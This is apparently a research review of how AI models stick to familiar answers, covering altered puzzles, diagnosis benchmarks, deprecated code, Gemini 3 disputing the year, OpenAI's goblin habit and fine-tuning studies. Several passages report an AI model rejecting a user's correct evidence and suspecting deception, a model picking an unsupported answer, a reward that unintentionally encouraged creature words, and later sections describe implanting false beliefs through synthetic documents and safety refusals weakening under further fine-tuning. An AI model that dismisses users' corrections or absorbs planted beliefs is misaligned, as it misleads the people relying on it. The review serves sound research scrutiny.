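In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, each pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the monthly number of pairs is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number should stay at one. A model that answered without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

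The full test has 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. Jang and colleagues gave them to models that reason at length and to matching models that do not.

| Accuracy on altered puzzles | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
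| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

Each Qwen3 model can run with or without reasoning, so a difference in training cannot explain its large drop.

Jang and colleagues tried to rule out misreading. They had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt reflected the correct solution, then calculated accuracy for the attempts that passed. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B passed this check 97% of the time but solved only 38% of the puzzles. The check was lenient, since one step similar to the correct solution was enough to pass, but the result suggests that the model rarely overlooked the changed condition altogether.

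The same check is a poor way to compare models whose answers differ greatly in length. A short answer may fit entirely within 15 paragraphs, so GPT-4o-mini could see whether it reached the right solution. Filtering out the attempts that failed the check raises Qwen2.5-32B's puzzle accuracy from 30% to 41%, putting it slightly ahead of QwQ-32B, which had scored higher.

A model might also ignore an odd condition because it looks like a typing error, which would often be a reasonable assumption. To test this, the researchers added hints stating that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow it as written. On one set of altered maths problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. Suspected typos therefore seem to explain some of the failures, but not most.

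The maths results have another weakness. AI models wrote the altered problems and solutions, and a person checked them, but three of the six printed samples are faulty. One accepts *x* = −1 as a solution to an equation where that value causes division by zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value when 1/84 is possible, and a third requires a minimum that does not exist. A model that solved these problems correctly would lose marks, and the models best at maths would lose the most. The puzzle results are more trustworthy because the puzzles need almost no calculation.

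One puzzle, which closely resembles Luchins's water jars, is to measure exactly 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. The solution in the answer key is to fill the 3-gallon jug, but filling the 5-gallon jug and pouring off 2 gallons also works. A model that chose the longer method would be following a familiar pattern and still be correct, as Luchins's participants were on his critical problems.

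### Why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other

*Inverse IFEval* found that reasoning helped models depart from their habits, whereas Jang and colleagues found that it often made them fall back on familiar solutions. The two results are easier to reconcile when we separate the types of instruction. The scores below compare the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly with the version that reasons first.

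| Type of instruction | English, direct | English, reasoning | Chinese, direct | Chinese, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 40 | 54 | 43 | 71 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 22 | 58 | 20 | 95 |
| Misleading resemblance | 47 | 40 | 58 | 63 |
| Flawed question | 35 | 6 | 45 | 17 |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores for deliberately wrong answers but lowered those for flawed questions in both languages. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern. Results were mixed on problems that misleadingly resemble a familiar one, which are the closest match to Jang and colleagues' puzzles.

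When the goal is clear, a model can use its reasoning to check a plan against the instruction. It can work out the correct answers to ten easy questions and then change five of them. But it can also use its reasoning to justify departing from what a question says if the question seems wrong. In one flawed problem, Claude 4 Opus correctly calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". Someone taking a school test might do the same, so this is a questionable example of rigidity. The rabbit puzzle is a better one because nothing forced the model to reject the stated condition.

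This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. Longer reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text). This raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51% but lowered it on the original problems from 73% to 29%. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered problems at medium or high reasoning effort than at low effort.

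### Diagnoses that should change with the evidence

A doctor who has seen many similar patients may diagnose a common disease and overlook the detail that points to another. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this error with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the evidence that distinguishes the first case's diagnosis from a competing one.

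In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker with a personal and family history of collapsed lung has sudden chest pain and trouble breathing. The correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered case keeps the family history but replaces his own earlier collapsed lung with an earlier blood clot in a deep vein, which is meant to change the diagnosis to a clot in the lung. The model that Chen and colleagues used for this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

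Their main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs with the first diagnosis correct and then repeated ÷ pairs with the first diagnosis correct

It excludes pairs in which the model got the first case wrong, because repeating a wrong diagnosis would not show that the model had failed to update a correct one. The table divides the remaining pairs by what the model did on the altered case.

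| Model | First case correct | Then: altered case correct | Then: first diagnosis repeated (bias trap rate) | Then: another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
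| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

These high rates are partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only patients whose two leading diagnoses had probabilities within 0.5 percentage points of each other, so that models would have to rely on the evidence instead of on which disease is more common. As a result, many of the first cases were hard to decide. A model that chose at random between the two diseases would have a bias trap rate of 50% even without a mental set.

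Random guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because it would get half the altered cases right, and the models in the table got at most 29%. They clearly leaned towards the first disease. However, the measure includes only pairs in which the model had already chosen that disease, so it selects for cases where the model leaned that way from the start. Reversing the pairs, so that each altered case came first, would show whether models stick to whichever diagnosis fits the original details or just prefer certain diseases.

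Some of the errors may be oversights. An audit by GPT-5, partly checked by people, found that in more than 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed evidence. In the rest, it mentioned the evidence but either gave it too little weight or explained it away. These errors are closer to what Luchins and the chess researchers observed, although eye-movement studies suggest that a familiar idea can also cause oversights by directing attention elsewhere.

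Sticking with the first diagnosis may sometimes be reasonable too. The young smoker in the example still has a family history of collapsed lungs, and a doctor would probably order a scan before deciding. Four doctors approved 96% of the 1,500 pairs they reviewed, but they were answering yes-or-no questions about each pair's quality. A stricter test would have doctors diagnose the altered cases without knowing the intended answer. If they disagreed with one another, a model that chose the "wrong" disease would not necessarily be rigid.

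Chen and colleagues also argue that larger models do not resist this error better, and that stronger medical knowledge may make models more likely to ignore contrary evidence. Their data support the first claim only weakly. Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so results from those models are hard to relate to size. Within the Qwen3 family, the bias trap rate fell from 54% at 14 billion weights to 43% at 32 billion, and was still 43% at 235 billion. Size seems to help up to a point, much as it did for Llama 3 on replaced values.

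The second claim depends too heavily on the bias trap rate. Lingshu-7B has a lower rate than GPT-5, but mostly because it gives some third disease more often. GPT-5 got both cases right in 15.8% of all pairs, more than any other model that worked without an agent framework, and Lingshu-7B did so in 3.2%. (An agent that Chen and colleagues designed did better still.)

### Two more direct tests of mental set

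*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's procedure. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel and leave only 5 + 9 to add. In other problems no number repeats, so the solver has to do the full calculation. The researchers showed three models examples of one type, then tested them on the other. If the examples created a mental set, models that had just seen full calculations should have overlooked the shortcut.

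They found almost no sign of this. The examples did not change how many steps the models took, and in most conditions they raised accuracy. Haq and colleagues still conclude that the models had a mental set, because they took three steps instead of one when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But a model that follows that request is not persisting with an old method.

The study has only six problems of each type, too few to settle the question. Its printed answer key is also wrong for three of the twelve. For example, it gives 15 as the answer to 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, when the answer is 19. By this key, someone who solved every problem correctly would score 67% on the shortcut problems and 83% on the others. GPT-4o got those scores when it reasoned in writing, with or without the earlier examples, so it probably made no mistakes.

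*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known study of the Einstellung effect in language models. It used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. The writers deliberately include clues that seem to belong together but do not. One puzzle contains Churchill, Marx and Castro, which suggest a group of political figures, although Churchill belongs with animals from advertisements and Castro with gay neighbourhoods. GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 puzzles, while contestants had solved 285.

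That gap could simply reflect weak general knowledge, particularly of British culture, so the researchers made new puzzles by swapping groups between the old ones. This kept the same words and groups but broke up most of the planted false connections. GPT-4's best result rose to 68 solved puzzles. It solved up to 471 in another set, which used simple word categories and had no planted false connections, though those puzzles were also easier in other ways.

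GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Swapping the groups was useful because it reduced the misleading associations without changing the words or the knowledge required. But it may also have made the groups easier to tell apart in general, and the study did not test whether people also found the swapped puzzles easier.

The newer benchmarks could use a similar comparison. For the rabbit puzzle, researchers could write an equally hard puzzle about an invented machine, unlike any famous problem, with the same kind of unexpected condition. If a model ignored the condition just as often there, familiarity with the famous puzzle would not explain the error. Researchers could also ask the model to restate the condition before solving either version, to check whether it had misread it. The comparison would vary how strongly pretraining favours a wrong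 answer, though it would not remove the effects of pretraining.

### Retired functions in code

Programmers ran into this problem in their everyday work well before researchers built benchmarks for it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested models that complete partly written code and found that all of them had trouble with deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and may later remove. According to Ashik and colleagues, the models used deprecated functions in 25 to 38% of their predictions across eight Python libraries.

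The models had no up-to-date information about which functions were deprecated, so this does not show that they resisted an instruction. The code surrounding the gap also affected the results in the 2024 study. If a program was written for an old version of a library, continuing in the old style may be the right choice, since a newer function might not exist in that version.

Later studies gave the model the missing information. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) first has a model solve a programming problem and records which functions and operators it uses. A new prompt then says that one of them is deprecated, and the researchers check whether the model still uses it. In some versions, the prompt also names a replacement. For those versions, the researchers count an answer as old only if it contains the deprecated function or operator and not the replacement. They put answers that contain both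 or neither in a separate category.

This design targets each model's own default instead of assuming that all models have the same one, and its separate category distinguishes intrusions from other mistakes. But the deprecations are invented. An ordinary Python operator still works even if the prompt describes it as deprecated, so some of a model's old answers could reflect accurate knowledge, which may be a good reason to doubt the prompt.

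Ashik and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using real changes. When models had only a short description of the change, 43% of the programs that adopted at least part of it ran successfully. Full documentation raised that figure to 66%, and prompts that encouraged reasoning and self-checking added about 11 percentage points. When a program used the updated function but failed to run, the most common cause was incorrect use, such as wrong parameters (27%) or behaviour the model had invented (16%). Counting every broken program as a return to old behaviour would therefore overestimate interference.

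### Doubts about the current year

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly rejected his evidence and suggested he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

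This looks like a strong old answer overriding a correction in the prompt. However, the news articles all describe the same conversation, so they count as one piece of evidence. People are also more likely to share a funny failure than one of the many conversations in which a model accepts the date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions other users who described similar arguments with language models, but we cannot tell from such stories how common the problem is.

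The behaviour also appeared outside Karpathy's conversation. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking the model to edit nonfiction about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The writer says most of the experiments in the post are easy to repeat, which makes the post more useful evidence than one striking conversation.

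Even a repeatable result would not establish the cause. Readers discussing *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, or that it had been trained against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides misleading text or commands in material that a model reads. Either could make a model less likely to accept claims in a prompt, even if no older answer competed with them.

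A model can reasonably be cautious about unsupported claims, but it should not assume that the year is still 2024. Developers release models months after their training data ends, and people then use them for months or years. A model should therefore treat the current date as later than anything it learned about in training.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by telling the model that the year was 2023, 2025 or 2027, with equally strong evidence each time. If it rejected all three, general distrust would be the more likely cause. If it kept returning to 2024, that would suggest an entrenched answer. Unlike people who perseverate in a card-sorting test, the model in Karpathy's conversation changed its answer when given a source it treated as reliable.

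### The goblins in ChatGPT

Companies can measure their models' habits across far more conversations than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, a reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

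OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but as creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then went into the fine-tuning data for later models. Gershman and colleagues' theory of latent causes describes animals that keep separate memories for separate situations, but here training for one situation changed behaviour in others.

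OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Its fine-tuning data still contained many mentions of goblins, so the model may have been learning the habit again rather than keeping an old one despite new training.

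OpenAI added an instruction to the text given to Codex, its coding assistant, before every task. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that this text twice told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The need for such an instruction shows that the habit of mentioning them was strong enough to bother users. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the instruction worked, because it gives no figures for how often Codex mentioned goblins before and after the change.

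OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so outsiders could run the same tasks with and without the instruction and count how often creatures are mentioned. This would measure how well a prompt can suppress an entrenched habit. Finding out how earlier training makes the habit harder to replace would require models with different training histories.

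## Fine-tuning experiments: slow learning and the return of old behaviour

Researchers can give two copies of a network different training and then teach both the same thing, which provides the control group that studies of finished models lack. A serious objection to looking for proactive interference in training is that neural networks are much better known for losing old learning than for keeping it.

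### Networks that forget

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 5 and 5 + 1, and then 17 sums that involve adding two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the new ones, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen saw the same collapse when they simulated Barnes and Underwood's word-pair experiment, in which people had forgotten the first list only gradually.

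Catastrophic forgetting, an extreme form of retroactive interference, can occur alongside proactive interference. In the one-weight example, the network that starts with the old answer needs extra steps to learn the new one, and then keeps almost no trace of the old one.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the network has lost the information. Ebbinghaus measured what was left of a forgotten list by learning it again and working out how much effort he saved:

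savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) ÷ effort to learn

If a network needs 100 training steps to learn a set of sums, and 20 steps to relearn them after failing every test, the savings are 80%. French describes experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting is more thorough. A network that has practised any sums may learn new ones quickly, so as a control, researchers should also count the steps it needs to learn sums it has never seen.

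*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test. The researchers taught a language model facts about one group of invented people, then about a second group, and its accuracy on the first group collapsed early in the second round of training. When they retrained it on half of the first group, it recovered most of its accuracy on the other half too, although those people were not in the retraining data. Learning one person's birthday cannot teach a model someone else's, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The model had apparently forgotten how to answer that kind of question.

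Animals can also forget thoroughly. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

A model may therefore never give its old answer on a test, yet still hold it in its weights and need very little training to give it again. So researchers have to ask separately whether old training slows new learning and whether old behaviour comes back.

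### Early training that harms later learning

Most of the early evidence on slow learning comes from image recognition and simulated robots. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) warm-started networks by training them on half of a set of labelled images and then on the whole set. Their control networks began with random weights and trained on the whole set from the start. The table shows how accurately each 18-layer network labelled images it had not seen. SGD and Adam are two versions of gradient descent.

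| Images and training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object), SGD | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), SGD | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| SVHN, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The warm-started networks learned the training images as well as the fresh networks and needed less time in the second phase, but they did worse on new images. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause this harm.

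Ash and Adams could close the gap by changing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. But the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones. The warm-started networks' final weights bore little resemblance to their starting weights, so they seem to have caught up by discarding their early learning.

The control is sound because both groups finished with the same data. But every label in the first half was still correct in the second phase, so the networks had no outdated answer to overcome. The experiment shows that early training on a narrow sample can do lasting harm, which is a different problem from learning house-LEASE after house-RENT.

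*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports more extreme harm from early training in programs that learn by trial and error. These programs store their past attempts and train on them repeatedly. The researchers let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

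A badly trained robot might simply collect useless experience. To check this, Nikishin and colleagues took a robot that had failed after milder over-practice, with nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a network with fresh weights. The new network's performance rose quickly and approached the best possible level. The experience was therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem lay in the old network. (The fresh network also had a large and varied record to practise on from the beginning, whereas the old one had started with very little. This fits the researchers' view that the harm comes from training too hard on too little.)

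### Losing the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each task, the networks learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a drop in accuracy would mean that the networks had become worse at learning. An earlier paper by the same group, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a far simpler linear network.

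In another experiment, the researchers added new image categories five at a time and kept training the network on the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 categories. With all 100 categories, the continually trained network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch, and many of the continually trained network's internal units had almost stopped responding.

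This is good evidence that long earlier training can damage later learning, but the damage is not specific to any old answer. Telling cats from houses has no obvious conflict with telling stop signs from buses. Dohare and colleagues saw a collapse even when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time.

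These experiments mostly measure loss of plasticity, which is closer to the tiredness that Bergström ruled out with his second deck of cards than to interference. A network that has lost plasticity should learn any new task badly, whereas proactive interference should be worst when the new task contradicts the old one.

We also can't assume that large language models have lost plasticity by the time developers fine-tune them. Dohare and colleagues tested much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. In those networks, keeping the weights small or resetting little-used units largely prevented the loss of plasticity.

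### Longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to current practice in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, that its developers had saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

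The drop in instruction-following could be an example of proactive interference, as the paper's title suggests, but much of the damage was to abilities from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the copies to answer questions about images, those with longer pretraining kept getting better at the new task while losing more of their performance on other tests. This is retroactive interference, and longer pretraining made the models more vulnerable to it.

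Springer and colleagues found no such effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model was not trained for long enough to show it.

OLMo's developers had also lowered the learning rate during pretraining, so the later copies differed in more than how much text they had been trained on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. The models pretrained for longer still turned out to be more fragile. Even random noise of a fixed size, added to the weights, worsened their predictions more than those of models pretrained for less time.

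Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to "sharpness", which measures how steeply a model's error rises when its weights move in the most sensitive direction. A simple case shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose that a weight is a distance *w* from its best value and the error is ½*sw*², where *s* is the sharpness. With a learning rate of *r*, one step of gradient descent gives:

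new distance = (1 − *rs*) × old distance

The weight settles only if *rs*, the learning rate times the sharpness, is less than 2. With a sharpness of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight's distance from its best value halves at every step. If the learning rate is 0.05 instead, the weight overshoots and the distance grows by half at every step. Lowering the learning rate late in pretraining therefore lets a model settle in a sharp region, but larger steps during fine-tuning can move the model out again.

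Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that real language models, which are trained with more complicated algorithms, behave this way. But their experiments fit the account. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each and compared versions that had learned the new examples equally well. Versions trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability.

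Rofin and colleagues conclude that overtrained models learn new features, and lose old ones, more easily. If they are right, this counts against the idea that longer pretraining makes old behaviour harder to replace, and a model can do worse after fine-tuning because it changed too easily.

### The same task for people and networks

The studies described so far had no human participants. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues gave the same task to 305 people and to a small network matched to each person.

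The learners had to remember where six plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. In task A, every plant's winter location followed from its summer one by a fixed rule, such as a rotation of 120 degrees clockwise. Task B had six new plants, and its rule was the same for one group, 30 degrees different for a second group and 180 degrees different for a third. The researchers then tested all the learners on task A again.

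| Change in the rule | First attempts at task B | Return to task A |
|---|---|---|
| None | People and networks reuse the rule successfully | Little change |
| 30 degrees | Both do fairly well, with people's errors leaning towards the old rule | Many people, and the networks, use the task B rule |
| 180 degrees | Both do badly | Most people, and the networks, go back to the task A rule |

Similar tasks were therefore easier to learn one after the other but also easier to mix up later. When the rule changed by 30 degrees, the networks adjusted what they had already learned, which was quick but overwrote the first rule. When it changed by 180 degrees, they learned the new rule separately and kept the old one.

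Holton and colleagues use "interference" for the errors on returning to task A, which are retroactive. Proactive interference appears as a lean towards the old rule at the start of task B. However, nobody had told the participants that the rule had changed, and they had only just seen the new plants. The old rule was a sensible first guess, so these errors do not show that people persisted with a rule they knew to be wrong.

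The study had no group that learned only task B, so it cannot show that task A slowed the learning of task B. The closest substitute is the same learners' performance on task A, when they had no earlier rule. When the networks learned a rule 180 degrees away, they began with a delay much like the one at the start of task A. They seem to have learned the new rule from scratch, without the old rule slowing them further. People in that group reached 82% accuracy on both tasks, but by task B they had practised the procedure, which could hide a small slowing effect.

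Of the 80 people analysed in the 30-degree group, 38 mostly used the task B rule when they returned to task A, and the other 42 mostly went back to the original rule. The 38 had lost only 6 percentage points of accuracy when they switched to task B, compared with 21 for the others. The 38 were also better at applying the task A rule to a plant whose winter location they had never seen, but worse at remembering individual summer locations.

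At the end of the study, the people who had mixed up the rules correctly recalled whether a plant came from the first or second half 75.5% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the others. This fits the idea that people confuse old and new answers when they lose track of which came first, although mixing up the rules could also have made the order harder to remember.

Holton and colleagues reproduced both patterns by changing the size of the networks' starting weights. Networks with small starting weights shared more between the tasks and always used the task B rule at the end, while networks with large starting weights used it about 20% of the time. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with networks that had a separate module for each task, in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*. The modules affected how the networks organised the tasks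 when the starting weights were small, but made little difference when the weights were large.

The plants in task B were new, so the experiment is not a true A-B, A-C design. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, a mathematical analysis of simple networks, comes closer. It found that similar inputs with dissimilar outputs are the worst combination, harming both learning of the new task and memory of the old one. Dissimilar inputs with similar outputs did relatively little harm. This supports the prediction that interference grows with cue similarity, at least in simple networks.

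### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have a built-in tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining. The paper calls this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next piece of text a probability of *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to store it. A piece with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

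When a model of limited size has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one together, it cannot fit both perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the huge one well. Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for fine-tuning, and a still smaller one for further training. In their theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor roughly equal to the size of the pretraining dataset divided by that of the fine-tuning dataset. With a million pretraining documents and a thousand fine-tuning examples, the factor would be about a thousand.

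They compare pretraining and fine-tuning to a stiff spring and a loose spring joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but a spring a thousand times stiffer stretches a thousandth as far.

The theorem assumes that the data sets are independent and do not overlap, that a few responses make up much of each set (a pattern called a Pareto distribution), and that larger models capture longer sequences. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main weakness of their theory.

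The order of training may be a bigger problem. The theorem describes a model trained on all three sets pooled, whereas real models are trained on them one after another. Suppose that 90% of a million pretraining documents support an old answer, and that none of a thousand fine-tuning examples do. The old answer's share of the pooled data would be 900,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or 89.9%, so fine-tuning would hardly matter. In practice, a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, because they come last. Proactive interference also depends on order, so a theorem that leaves order out cannot establish it.

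Ji and colleagues also make a sign error. They define their measure of fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value is better, but then state that a lower value is better. Under the printed definition, the theorem would imply that further training improves the model's fit to both older datasets, which is clearly the opposite of what they intend.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

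The experiments matter more than the theorem. Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining and whether they rebound towards it.

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, researchers fine-tuned a model in three equal stages, saved a copy after each, and collected the copies' answers to new questions. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers. If models resist fine-tuning, it should be easier to return a later copy to earlier behaviour than to move an earlier copy towards later behaviour.

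Going backwards to an earlier copy was easier than going forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three data sets and three pairs of copies. Some of the gaps were large. When Llama 3 8B was trained on general instructions, the average error was 0.227 going backwards from the third copy to the second and 0.323 going forwards. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

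The consistency is striking, but the two directions used different answers. If the earlier copies gave simpler or more predictable answers, they would be easier for any model to learn. The researchers could have checked this by training an unrelated model on both sets. The later copy had also been through the earlier stage, so it was relearning, which savings would make easier whether or not pretraining had a special influence.

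To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. They found a similar pattern when they trained models first on safe answers and then on unsafe ones.

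They interpret the steep fall as a return to pretraining. But the last round of training taught the models to write negative reviews, so any model that learned from it would become less positive. The experiment lacks a control model trained on the negative reviews but never on the positive ones.

A simple return to pretraining also does not easily explain why the models with the most positive training ended up the least positive. If every model were returning to the same starting point, those with more positive training should have reached it later or ended at the same place as the others.

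Another possible explanation is that the extra positive reviews taught the models that sentiment was the feature that mattered, which would make it easy to switch from positive to negative. The rats that had extra practice may have learned the reversed rule in fewer trials for a similar reason. This comparison is speculative and only partly fits, since those rats also held on to the old choice for longer at first. Sharpness could also explain the result, if the extra training left those models more sensitive to any change.

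### Does the amount of data explain it?

If the amount of pretraining data drives rebound, models trained on more data should show stronger rebound. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They also found stronger rebound in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

The TinyLlama result has the same problem as the OLMo result. If the learning rate fell during pretraining, as it usually does, the later copies may have changed faster because they were sharper, not because they had been trained on more old data. Only a comparison of models that finish pretraining in the same way can separate these explanations.

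Work on safety training gives a more direct reason to doubt that the amount of training data alone explains the return of old behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on harmless material can weaken those refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on equal-sized sets drawn from the same collection of harmless examples. Some sets weakened the models' safety behaviour much more than others, and those sets also left the models closer to their pretrained versions.

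The sets contained the same number of examples, so their size cannot explain the difference. The content of the new training matters too. The size of a fine-tuning set is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and a model needs new safety tests even after harmless training.

Bach and colleagues also measured how close each model ended up to its pretrained version. This is better evidence of a return than a drop in refusals would be, because a model might refuse less often after forgetting its safety training without returning to earlier behaviour. Still, their comparison does not prove proactive interference, because it has no control model that never learned the pretrained behaviour.

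### Facts implanted by training

Facts are easier to control than general behaviour because researchers can choose the exact old and new answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models. To measure how deeply the models had absorbed these facts, they tested whether a model would use the new fact in related problems, such as estimates that required several steps of reasoning, and whether it would keep to the fact when challenged or asked to check its own answer.

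Stating a fact in a prompt or editing a few selected weights did not produce lasting belief in it. Fine-tuning on many generated documents that treated the fact as true often did, and the model then used the fact much as it used real knowledge. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle even after this training.

Fine-tuning experiments provide some of the most relevant evidence for the prediction that stronger old answers are harder to replace. A model can learn to give a new answer and still abandon it when questioned further, so asking each question only once will overestimate how well the training worked.

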